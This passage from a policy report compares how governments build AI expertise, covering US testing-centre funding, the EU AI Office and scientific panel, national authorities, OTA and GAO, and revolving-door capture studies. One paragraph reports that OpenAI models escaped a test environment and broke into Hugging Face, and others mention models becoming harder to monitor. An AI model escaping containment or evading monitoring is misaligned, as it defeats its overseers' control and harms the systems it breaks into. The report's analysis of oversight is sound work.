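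Obernolte himself thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year. House Science Committee records show that he proposed and then withdrew an amendment for that sum and another that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts to do its job. There are two explanations for the lower figure, and both could be true. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports Obernolte's view that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer attributes it to a House rule that limits how much new funding such a bill can authorise, and the limit was then $20 million.

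| Amount per year | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Regular funding from Congress | Unchanged since the 2024 financial year |
| About $15 million | Regular funding plus half of the two-year loan | The centre's approximate budget for 2026 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, for 2027 to 2032 | Through committee, with no sign of a vote in the full House |
| $100 million | A wider AI bill, for 2027 to 2029 | Republicans hope to pass it before 3 January |

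Obernolte and Trahan first drafted the wider bill as a single 269-page text, then split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none had reached the House floor and that Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. On 24 November House Republicans still aimed to pass the package before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

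Recombining the bills could hurt the centre. Almost everyone on the science committee's record wants to keep the centre, but the original draft would also have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how developers build AI models. Most Democrats oppose that block, and they have little reason to accept it in December when they will control both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already rewriting the package's main safety bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

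If H.R. 9363 doesn't pass by 3 January, it lapses and its supporters have to start again. That might only delay it. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, so a bill written by her party could provide more money.

### What would make the centre last?

The centre has had a mission that both parties want, which could help a unit like this survive and keep its independence. It has not had a founding statute, multi-year funding, a protected director or a duty to publish, which could also help.

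The shared mission best explains the centre's survival. It kept its place in NIST, its $10 million, its testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that officials renegotiated the earlier company agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and then added three more developers. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in January 2026 Obernolte said it would be unhealthy for every new administration to set up a new agency, and that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre should have a basis in law.

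Support from both parties did much less for the centre's independence. The conflicts of 2026 were mostly inside the administration, between White House offices, security agencies and the Commerce Department. Budd and Khanna, from opposite parties, both objected to the limits on publication, but neither could lift them. The shared mission is also narrow. Republicans and Democrats both want to know whether a Chinese model can hack a power company, but they may want different answers about an American model that a company is eager to release.

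A statute would protect the centre from a commerce secretary who wanted to close it, and might make its jobs more attractive. Congress could still stop funding it, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment, even though that office had a founding statute. PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, reports that the section of H.R. 9363 establishing the centre would expire five years after becoming law. If Trump signed the bill in January 2027, the section would expire in January 2032, partway through the last financial year for which the bill authorises money.

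The centre's place in government matters too. Draft text from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a study of whether to move it out of NIST, either into another Commerce agency or as a separate agency within Commerce. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed the Energy, State or Defense departments instead, because Commerce exists to promote growth and may not want to delay a product. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets. But a security agency would probably publish less, and the June order has already moved the work in that direction.

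H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for the centre but would not guarantee it, because Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Current federal funding runs out after 11 December 2026. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports talks on an extension of about three months. Such extensions usually hold agencies at the previous year's level, so the centre could be well into 2027 before it receives any increase. Short-term funding would also make it hard to offer specialists two-year posts, although Kratsios wants the centre to recruit them for "tours of duty".

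A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for a stated cause, would have made it harder to remove Burns after four days. But the White House could still have vetoed him a week earlier, and a court might not uphold the restriction because presidents have broad powers to dismiss executive officials. A permanent deputy with technical experience may be more useful. The centre tested models under Fall and published the Kimi K3 assessment in the month he left, which suggests that the staff below the director kept its work going.

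A legal duty to publish would have made the most difference in 2026. The law could require the centre to release a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of finishing it, or tell the relevant committees in Congress what it was withholding and on whose instructions. The centre could keep secret the details someone would need to carry out an attack. To keep companies cooperating, it would also need to leave out trade secrets and weaknesses that developers hadn't yet fixed.

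Letters from individual members of Congress are a poor substitute. In October 2026 Lofgren complained that the Commerce Department hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). From January her party's committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. The subpoenas may eventually uncover the missing assessments, but by then companies will probably have replaced many of the models the centre tested.

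## Which designs do the EU, smaller states and legislatures use?

Britain and the United States built testing institutes that have technical staff but can't compel AI companies to do anything. The European Union instead began with a law and a regulator, and the regulator is still recruiting technical staff. Other governments keep expertise in their departments, share it with other countries or rely on universities and state institutes. Some legislatures also employ their own advisers so they can check the government without depending on its experts.

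### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in 2024 to carry out the AI Act. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, several of which promote AI or fund research. Two units do most of the enforcement. The regulation and compliance unit handles the legal side, and the AI safety unit has to understand how developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

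On 2 August 2026 the office gained powers that UK AISI has never had. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, request access to them and order changes. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine for these developers at 3% of worldwide turnover.

The office took roughly two years to reach its planned size. In May 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. Axel Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament, complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* that by December the office had about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 people on that work. The office had about 145 staff in August 2026, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

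About half of them enforce the Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two enforcement units. Stan counts 36 in the unit that uses the new powers over frontier models, presumably the safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds. Some people may have left since then, or the two figures may count temporary staff differently.

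The think tank Pour Demain recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so it has reason to set the number high. But even if the Commission fills all the roughly 40 posts it has advertised for 2027, the two units will have only about 111 people, some of whom will work on other parts of the AI Act.

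### Why the office hires slowly

Low pay is usually blamed for the EU AI Office's trouble hiring, but it doesn't fully explain why Britain has hired faster. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from 2025, found advertised salaries equivalent to $55,000 to $120,000, far below what AI companies pay. But EU staff pay little tax, while an engineer on UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 takes home about £89,000, or $115,000, before pension contributions. Take-home pay in Brussels and London may therefore be fairly similar.

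Nationality rules probably matter more. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, while UK AISI can offer technical jobs to people from almost anywhere. Transformer also reports political pressure to balance hiring among the 27 nationalities. The European Commission (2026) encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries, but says it recruits on merit and reserves no posts for any nationality.

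The hiring process is also slow. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) asked candidates to register in a general EU recruitment database and send a separate form by 8 September 2026. The Commission keeps the forms and checks them whenever a post opens. It may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Someone who applied in September 2026 could wait until late 2027 and still not get an interview, because the posts depend on a budget that the EU had yet to agree. The 40 posts are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists.

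The Commission gives successful candidates a one-year contract, which it can extend to six years in total. UK AISI usually offers two years from the start. The Commission's contract is a worse offer to someone leaving a secure job, but that person could stay up to three times as long.

The office also left its most important technical posts empty for more than a year. When it opened in June 2024, it had no lead scientific adviser and no head of the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (2025) reported that it still had no adviser almost a year later, despite "dozens of applications". Both posts were still vacant in September 2025, after the rules on general-purpose models had begun to apply. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had become the adviser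 by the time enforcement began in August 2026. Britain instead recruited senior researchers first, and they could then judge other candidates.

### The first months of enforcement

The office used its powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set, about safety, security and outside testing, went to companies that included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

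*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The office was therefore ready to ask questions, which a few dozen lawyers and engineers can do, but it is less clear that it could check the answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups and several researchers pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. This is the cheap-talk problem again, although the AI Office can at least fine a company that lies to it.

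The office's legal power has a gap before models are released, which is when UK AISI is strongest. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. It wasn't clear that the office could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. UK AISI regularly gets access to models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

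Political pressure may also limit what the office does with its powers. Days before those powers took effect, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. More engineers would make it harder for a company to argue that a fine rested on a technical mistake, but they wouldn't remove the political pressure.

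### The scientific panel

The AI Act also gives the office a panel of 60 outside experts, who advise on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them. They serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Members can't be employees or contractors of a company that provides general-purpose models.

The panel gives the office access to people it couldn't hire. Up to a fifth of the members can come from outside the EU and its close partners, and they include Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, from the United States. But these experts have other jobs. The panel didn't meet in person until 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had held a special meeting in October on loss-of-control incidents and AI that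 improves itself.

The scientific panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert". If a simple majority of members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can formally warn the AI Office, which can then investigate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members can also ask the office to demand information from a company. At least a third of them, or 20 people on a full panel, must approve the request, and the office can refuse it.

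The Commission would find it hard to ignore an alert quietly, which gives the panel some protection against a leader who dislikes bad news. But the panel's members need evidence to raise an alert, and most of it belongs to the companies. The Commission was also late in setting up the panel. Applications closed in September 2025, but it did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began.

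### National authorities in the EU

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise most AI systems that businesses and public bodies use. They can examine a provider's documents, data and source code, and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. EU countries had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025.

A month after the deadline for naming a supervisor, only seven of the 27 EU countries had done so, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that the Commission's list of national contact points still had only eight entries by March 2026. In November 2026 Politico counted 16 countries that had missed the deadline and still hadn't made a final decision, according to 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном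 интеллекте* (2026). Ten of them had chosen an authority provisionally, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia hadn't chosen one.

That leaves 11 countries with a settled authority, though these authorities may not all have AI specialists. Nobody appears to have published a count of their technical staff. The delay in the other countries does less damage than it might have, because the EU has postponed its rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027. But the bans on certain uses of AI already apply, and a country without an authority has nobody to do its share of the enforcement.

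The countries that have chosen a contact point have picked very different kinds of agency. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Latvia a consumer protection body and Lithuania its communications regulator. These agencies start with different expertise. Latvia's officials, for example, presumably know more about misleading sales practices than about stolen model weights.

Some countries divide the work among several authorities. Ireland named about 15, according to Euronews (2025), while Cyprus gave the main roles to its communications commissioner. Ireland's approach draws on each regulator's knowledge of its industry. But if each of the 15 needed two AI specialists, Ireland would need 30, nearly as many people as Stan found supervising frontier models for the whole EU.

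### Chief AI officers and other spread-out expertise

The US government has taken the spread-out approach furthest. Each agency's chief AI officer is supposed to know how that agency uses AI, what could go wrong and whether staff are following the rules. The officer serves the agency's head and has power over the agency's own systems, including the power to waive some safeguards for a particular use. The officer's only power over AI companies is what the agency can negotiate as a customer.

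Nearly nine in ten of the officers whom Wang and colleagues identified held the title alongside another senior job, so agencies mostly gave it to people they already employed. This quickly makes someone responsible for AI, but it doesn't add any knowledge. Some of these officers may already have had expertise, since a person who runs an agency's technology may know a good deal about AI. To find out how many are specialists, researchers would need their qualifications and work histories, which agencies don't publish in any consistent form.

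*AI and the public administration* (IGAS, 2026), a review by three government inspectorates of the French state's use of AI, found that departments were each developing their own general tools for tasks such as summarising and translation, "without coordination or real pooling". The inspectors thought specialised tools, such as those for fighting fraud, were more promising, as long as departments developed them with the staff who would use them.

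That suggests dividing the work between departments and a central team. A tax office should have its own people working on fraud detection, because that work requires knowing how people cheat on their taxes. It doesn't need its own experts to test whether a chatbot leaks confidential text, since every department has that problem and one central team could do the testing for all of them.

### Singapore, Kenya and shared testing

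Small countries can't each employ 100 people to test frontier models. In 2024 Singapore instead made its AI safety institute out of the Digital Trust Centre, which had opened at Nanyang Technological University two years earlier with S$50 million in public funding. The centre's researchers study how to test AI and make it safer, and they advise the government but have no power over AI companies. Because the university employs them, the government can draw on their work without fitting them into civil service grades.

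Singapore has concentrated on work that larger institutes might neglect, such as testing models in Asian languages. It has also built free testing software and organised joint tests with other countries. This work gives it more influence than its size would suggest, but it still depends on companies for access to unreleased models.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how companies in richer countries attract researchers from poorer ones with higher pay and better equipment. Kenya's government therefore competes with foreign as well as local employers for researchers, usually with a smaller budget than Singapore's.

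Okolo and Raji also discuss a 2023 Kenyan bill that would create a professional society for robotics and AI and require licences to work in these fields. Critics called the bill too narrow and said it lacked effective enforcement. The society could tell the government who the local experts are. But its members would be the people it licensed, so the government would still need some expertise of its own to oversee them.

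Governments can share expertise instead of each building their own. Kenya and Singapore belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Commission. France was the first EU country to join, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

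The network's members can help each other by testing models together. Singapore helped lead a joint exercise, with results published in June 2025, that tested models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. Kenya could supply Kiswahili speakers who understood local ways of asking for something harmful, and it gained a testing method it would have struggled to develop alone. The larger institutes learned about weaknesses that English-speaking testers would have missed.

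The network can't compel companies to do anything, and its members keep their own staff and budgets. Membership also doesn't entitle Kenya to see a model that a developer has shown only to the British or American government. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy pools policy expertise in a similar way. Dozens of experts from across the continent contributed to it, but the strategy doesn't bind the Union's members.

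Many richer governments have also done more to set up AI institutions than to build the capacity to test AI systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, rated 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and on checking that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. The method would miss secret government testing, so it may understate what countries with strong intelligence agencies can do.

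### China's state-linked institutes

China's government gets its AI expertise from universities, ministry research institutes and laboratories that it funds or supervises, and has no single equivalent of UK AISI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for example, belongs to the industry ministry and tests AI systems. In February 2025 several such organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in discussions with foreign institutes.

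The contributors to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's assessment give some idea of how closely these groups work together. Zeng Yi is at both Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the other contributors include the ministry's academy, other universities, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent.

This arrangement lets officials consult many specialists without hiring them. The institutes have no general power to punish companies, but the internet regulator does. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register. Chinese officials therefore have a right to examine these services, whereas British officials need the companies' permission.

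The assessments also enforce political censorship, so officials also use their expertise for aims that have little to do with safety. An institute that depends on the state is poorly placed to publish findings that embarrass the state, and the quality of the advice it gives in private is hard to judge. Tran (2026) compares China with the United States and France in *Who Can Change Course?* and notes that English-language evidence on how Chinese policy works in practice is patchy.

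### The Office of Technology Assessment

All of these bodies serve the executive or answer to it. A legislature that relies on them has to trust what the government says about AI, much as a government without its own testers has to trust what companies say. In 1972, the US Congress tried to solve this problem by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which operated from 1974 to 1995.

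OTA was meant to tell Congress what new technologies could do and what might follow from them. By its last years it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year, which would be roughly $45 million today. That is more than four times the regular funding of the US testing centre. A typical study went through five stages:

1. A congressional committee asked for it, and a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, approved it.
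2. A small team of OTA staff did the research and hired outside contractors for specialised parts.
3. A panel of experts, companies and affected groups criticised the plan and the drafts, but didn't have to agree with the result.
4. Outside reviewers checked the report.
5. OTA published it with a set of policy options and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one.

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a board split equally between the two parties and made no recommendations, which made it harder for either party to dismiss a report as the other side's work. OTA could not order a company to provide anything, so it relied on cooperation and published evidence.

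A full OTA study often took 18 months or more. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete would grow about 14-fold in 18 months, so a report on AI's cyber abilities would be badly out of date when OTA published it. The same method would still suit questions whose answers change more slowly, such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

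Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself, and OTA was an easy target. Critics said it was slow and repeated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's plan for missile defence. Congress stopped the funding but never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive OTA by funding it again.

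OTA's equal representation of both parties kept its reports balanced but didn't prevent its closure. Its work was useful to many committees, yet few members would lose votes by closing it. Nobody has shown that the closure made later laws worse, and such an effect would be very hard to measure.

### GAO, POST and other advisers to legislatures

Part of OTA's role passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team with about 49 staff and planned to expand it to about 140, the size of OTA in its last years. The team writes long technology assessments, two-page explainers and audits of how agencies use AI.

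GAO has two advantages over OTA. It has a legal right to see most federal agencies' records, so it can check what they say about their AI systems. It is also much harder to close, because Congress needs an auditor whether or not it likes a report on technology. Its head serves a 15-year term, longer than any president can serve. But GAO has no general right to test a private company's model, and auditors are more used to checking what an agency has done than to predicting what a technology will do.

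The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is much smaller. Since 1989 it has given members of both Houses impartial briefings on scientific subjects, most about four pages long. A few permanent advisers write some of these after interviewing researchers, officials and companies, and outside experts review the drafts. Doctoral students on placements of about three months write many of the others. POST can't demand evidence or test models, but its briefings can help members ask ministers better questions.

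France gives more of the work to politicians. Its parliamentary technology office, OPECST, consists of members of both chambers, who write the reports themselves with help from staff. In November 2024 the office examined a report on AI by a deputy and two senators, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024). The leadership of both chambers had asked for it, which is rare. The three legislators could argue for their findings in debates and vote on them, which no OTA analyst could do, but they were also less likely than an analyst to know the technology well.

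Unlike these offices, a congressional fellow works for one member or committee. The fellow can help write an amendment overnight, but the other party has little reason to trust the fellow's advice.

### Comparing the designs

Governments usually take longer to obtain legal powers than to hire experts. The EU took more than five years to get from the first draft of the AI Act to full enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, while UK AISI hired more than 30 technical researchers in about a year. A government that already has a regulator with strong powers should therefore be able to get the experts it lacks by changing its hiring rules, but one with only a testing institute has to wait for its legislature to grant powers. If EU staff law allowed it, the AI Office could make much of that change by hiring non-EU citizens for technical posts and offering longer first contracts.

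A small country can probably make the best use of a few specialists by having them join shared tests and advise existing regulators. A legislature still needs its own advisers, and they seem to last longer inside a larger body that members can't do without. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the evidence is weakest for China.

| Design | Speed of hiring | Independence | Access to models | Legal power | Durability |
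|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute (UK AISI, US testing centre) | Fast in Britain, less so in the US | Moderate; political leaders can redirect it | Often before release, but voluntary | None over companies | Depends on political support |
| Regulator (European AI Office) | Slow | Moderate; part of the Commission | By right, but weak before release | Strong | High; an EU law requires the work |
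| Outside panel (EU scientific panel) | Slow to appoint | High | Mostly through the regulator | Can issue alerts and ask for information | Fairly high; members change |
| Officers in each department (US chief AI officers) | Fast, because most already work there | Low | As a customer | Over the agency's own use of AI | Moderate; survived a change of president |
| University institute and shared tests (Singapore, international network) | Probably fast | Moderate | Public models, or by agreement | None | Depends on grants and continued cooperation |
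| State-linked institutes (China) | Unclear; many experts already work there | Low | Through the regulator, for many public services | Held by the regulator | High while leaders support them |
| Legislature's advisers (OTA, GAO, POST) | Moderate | High from ministers, lower from legislators | No special access | GAO can demand agency records; POST has none | Low for OTA, high for GAO and POST |

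## Who pays for and influences the experts?

Many AI experts in government used to work for the companies they now oversee, and many will work for them again. In some programmes, a company or foundation pays them while they work in government. These ties can lead to a public body being captured by the companies it oversees or by those who fund or staff it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: fast-changing technology, companies that know more than their regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI meets all three. The paper also cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture, which covers any way special interests affect what the state does. That definition is too broad to help much here, because it includes cases where a company changes an official's mind with a good argument.

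An official who recommends letting a company release a model may be trying to win the company's favour, or may have read the test results and found little to worry about. Observers can rarely tell which from a single decision, but they can tell from many if the decisions vary with something that should be irrelevant, such as whether the company is recruiting.

| Form of capture | How it changes decisions | Evidence that would distinguish it from honest agreement |
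|---|---|---|
| Hope of a company job | Officials go easier on firms that might hire them | The same official is more lenient towards likely employers than towards other firms, especially when they are hiring |
| Shared outlook | Officials trust former colleagues and ask fewer questions | Officials miss more proven errors in work linked to their old employer, and the gap shrinks over the years |
| Dependence on company information | An agency softens its findings to keep its access | Findings become milder after a company threatens to withdraw, with no change in the test results |
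| Outside funding | A funder shapes who gets hired or what they work on | Offices with funded staff change their priorities more than similar offices without them |

### Evidence from patents and financial regulation

The best evidence that the hope of a future job makes officials more lenient comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that hired them.

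Examiners seem to have been lenient partly because they hoped for jobs, and not only because they admired the firms they later joined. They also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, which they might also have hoped to join. They were most lenient in years when firms were hiring, though an examiner's honest opinion of a firm shouldn't depend on the job market. Later patents cited the ones granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal.

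By contrast, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had been tougher in government if they later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% of them left for private law firms. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had cases with 28% higher damages, and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charging the chief executive, than those who joined a firm in the middle. Defence firms presumably want to hire lawyers who have shown they can win. On some measures, though, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who worked in Washington or later joined a firm with many former SEC staff.

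In *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), the watchdog Project On Government Oversight objected that the research by deHaan and colleagues covered only a small part of the SEC's work, leaving out rule-making and decisions to drop an investigation. The researchers acknowledge this limit. *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, provides some of the missing evidence. It examines what happened when a one-year restriction on contacting the agency after leaving began to apply to better-paid SEC staff. The lawyers covered by the restriction increased their enforcement activity, which suggests that the hope of a private job had been holding them back. Both studies could be right if lawyers who hope to move to private practice start fewer cases but fight harder in the ones they start.

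Job prospects could make staff at an AI institute either tougher or more lenient toward companies. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards impresses future employers, so the prospect of a company job probably encourages rigorous testing. An official who advises on whether to delay a release has less to gain from being tough on a company that may later hire them.

Past jobs can also matter. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) examined more than 19,000 reviews of companies' financial statements by SEC accountants, most of whom had worked for one of the four largest accounting firms. Review teams with no ties to the company's auditor caught 32% of the errors that companies later had to correct, while teams that included one of the auditor's former employees caught 16% to 19%, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*.

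Honest agreement can't easily explain that gap, because the errors were real. Toynbee suspects the bias is unconscious. It was strongest in the reviewers' first three to five years at the SEC, then began to fade. But a shared outlook doesn't always soften oversight. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and those who didn't.

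### Tech Force managers and their shares

Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, in instalments. Someone who resigns usually loses any unvested shares. Tech Force managers don't lose them, because they remain formally employed by their companies during their one or two years of leave.

US law makes it a crime for anyone except the government to pay a federal employee for government work. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded in March that the share arrangement doesn't generally break this law, for these reasons:

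1. The law forbids an outside payment only if there is an intentional, direct link between the payment and the government service.
2. In the case the federal personnel office described, the company had awarded the shares before anyone discussed Tech Force.
3. The instalments depended only on the manager remaining an employee, and would have continued during other kinds of leave.
4. The shares therefore rewarded earlier work for the company.

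The answer could change if a company made a discretionary award of shares around the time it nominated someone, or gave people on government leave better benefits than people on other similar leave.

The opinion doesn't settle whether these managers have a conflict of interest. A separate law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The personnel office asked the Justice Department to assume that the managers would stay out of anything affecting their own companies. It also said the managers would work on specific technology projects rather than make policy.

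Suppose a manager has $600,000 of unvested shares, due in 12 equal quarterly instalments. During a year in government, the manager would receive four instalments, worth $200,000 at the original price, which is more than the top salary on the General Schedule. If a government decision raised the share price by 10%, all 12 instalments would be worth a total of $60,000 more.

A manager from OpenAI would have to stay out of a contract with OpenAI, but OpenAI would also gain if the government delayed a rival's model, and almost any rule on frontier AI would affect the company. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). These managers can do little work on AI policy if agencies apply the recusal rule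 strictly, but they can affect the value of their own shares if agencies apply it loosely.

Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, argues that nearly anyone the government would want from the private sector has this kind of pay, so making recruits give it up would be unworkable. He is probably right about recruitment. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, reports that Kupor also plans more exchange programmes on the same legal basis, although he wouldn't rule out conflicts of interest.

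The closest parallel is Germany's accounting watchdog, which let its senior staff sit on the boards of public companies while they were still regulators. *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?* found that companies were less likely to face enforcement action after appointing one of these regulators, even though their accounts showed more signs of manipulation. A senior regulator has much more power over a company than a Tech Force manager should have, so the effect in the US should be smaller if recusal works.

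Tech Force's early-career recruits don't have this arrangement, but they may hope to work for a partner company later. The partners have promised to "create paths for Tech Force alumni into the private sector", according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*.

### Company access and free credits

A testing body can depend on companies even if none of its staff hope to work for one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few frontier companies, which exposes it to capture. Some companies have reportedly limited what evaluators can see or given them very little time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites research that found the same problem at government institutes, where working closely with companies also reduced willingness to pursue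 tougher enforcement.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, raised a related objection when UK AISI turned towards security in 2025. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, feared that superficial checks would clear AI systems for defence use before they were ready. She wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships", which is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's reliance on companies to grant access voluntarily. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that the narrower remit left out civil society's concerns and gave people affected by AI fewer ways to challenge it.

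UK AISI's public record since then gives little sign that it is lenient with companies. It was blunt about the limits of current safety measures in both its jailbreak results and its letter to Burnham. But companies can also gain from alarming results, so this bluntness doesn't prove that the institute is independent. Khlaaf's main concern was defence, where the institute is least likely to publish its findings.

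Companies have also begun to support government work directly. In October 2026 the UK announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models, but doesn't give the terms. At face value, the credits could exceed the £165 million of public money, but they will probably cost the companies much less than £200 million, because the price of using a model normally includes a profit.

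The credits could help researchers do work they couldn't otherwise afford, but could also make the programme dependent on two suppliers whose models it may need to criticise. If the lab builds its software around those models, replacing them will take time and money. A company could then influence the lab without threatening anyone, because the lab's managers would know that they could lose the credits. The government could reduce this risk by making the credits irrevocable, publishing the terms and paying for access to other companies' models as well.

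### The dispute over Horizon's funding

A foundation can have views on how governments should regulate AI models even if it doesn't sell them. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in Washington, including Horizon fellows. There were more than a dozen, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). They worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three worked for the senators leading on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and another had come straight from OpenAI to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

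Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks from AI and away from more immediate rules that would constrain companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress", the Washington Examiner reports. Open Philanthropy was linked to the industry through the $30 million it committed to OpenAI in 2017.

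Stretton's accusation is true only if the funder is acting for AI companies, and a past grant is weak evidence of that. The separate charge of favouring one view of AI risk could be true even if the funder were sincere and had no ties to industry.

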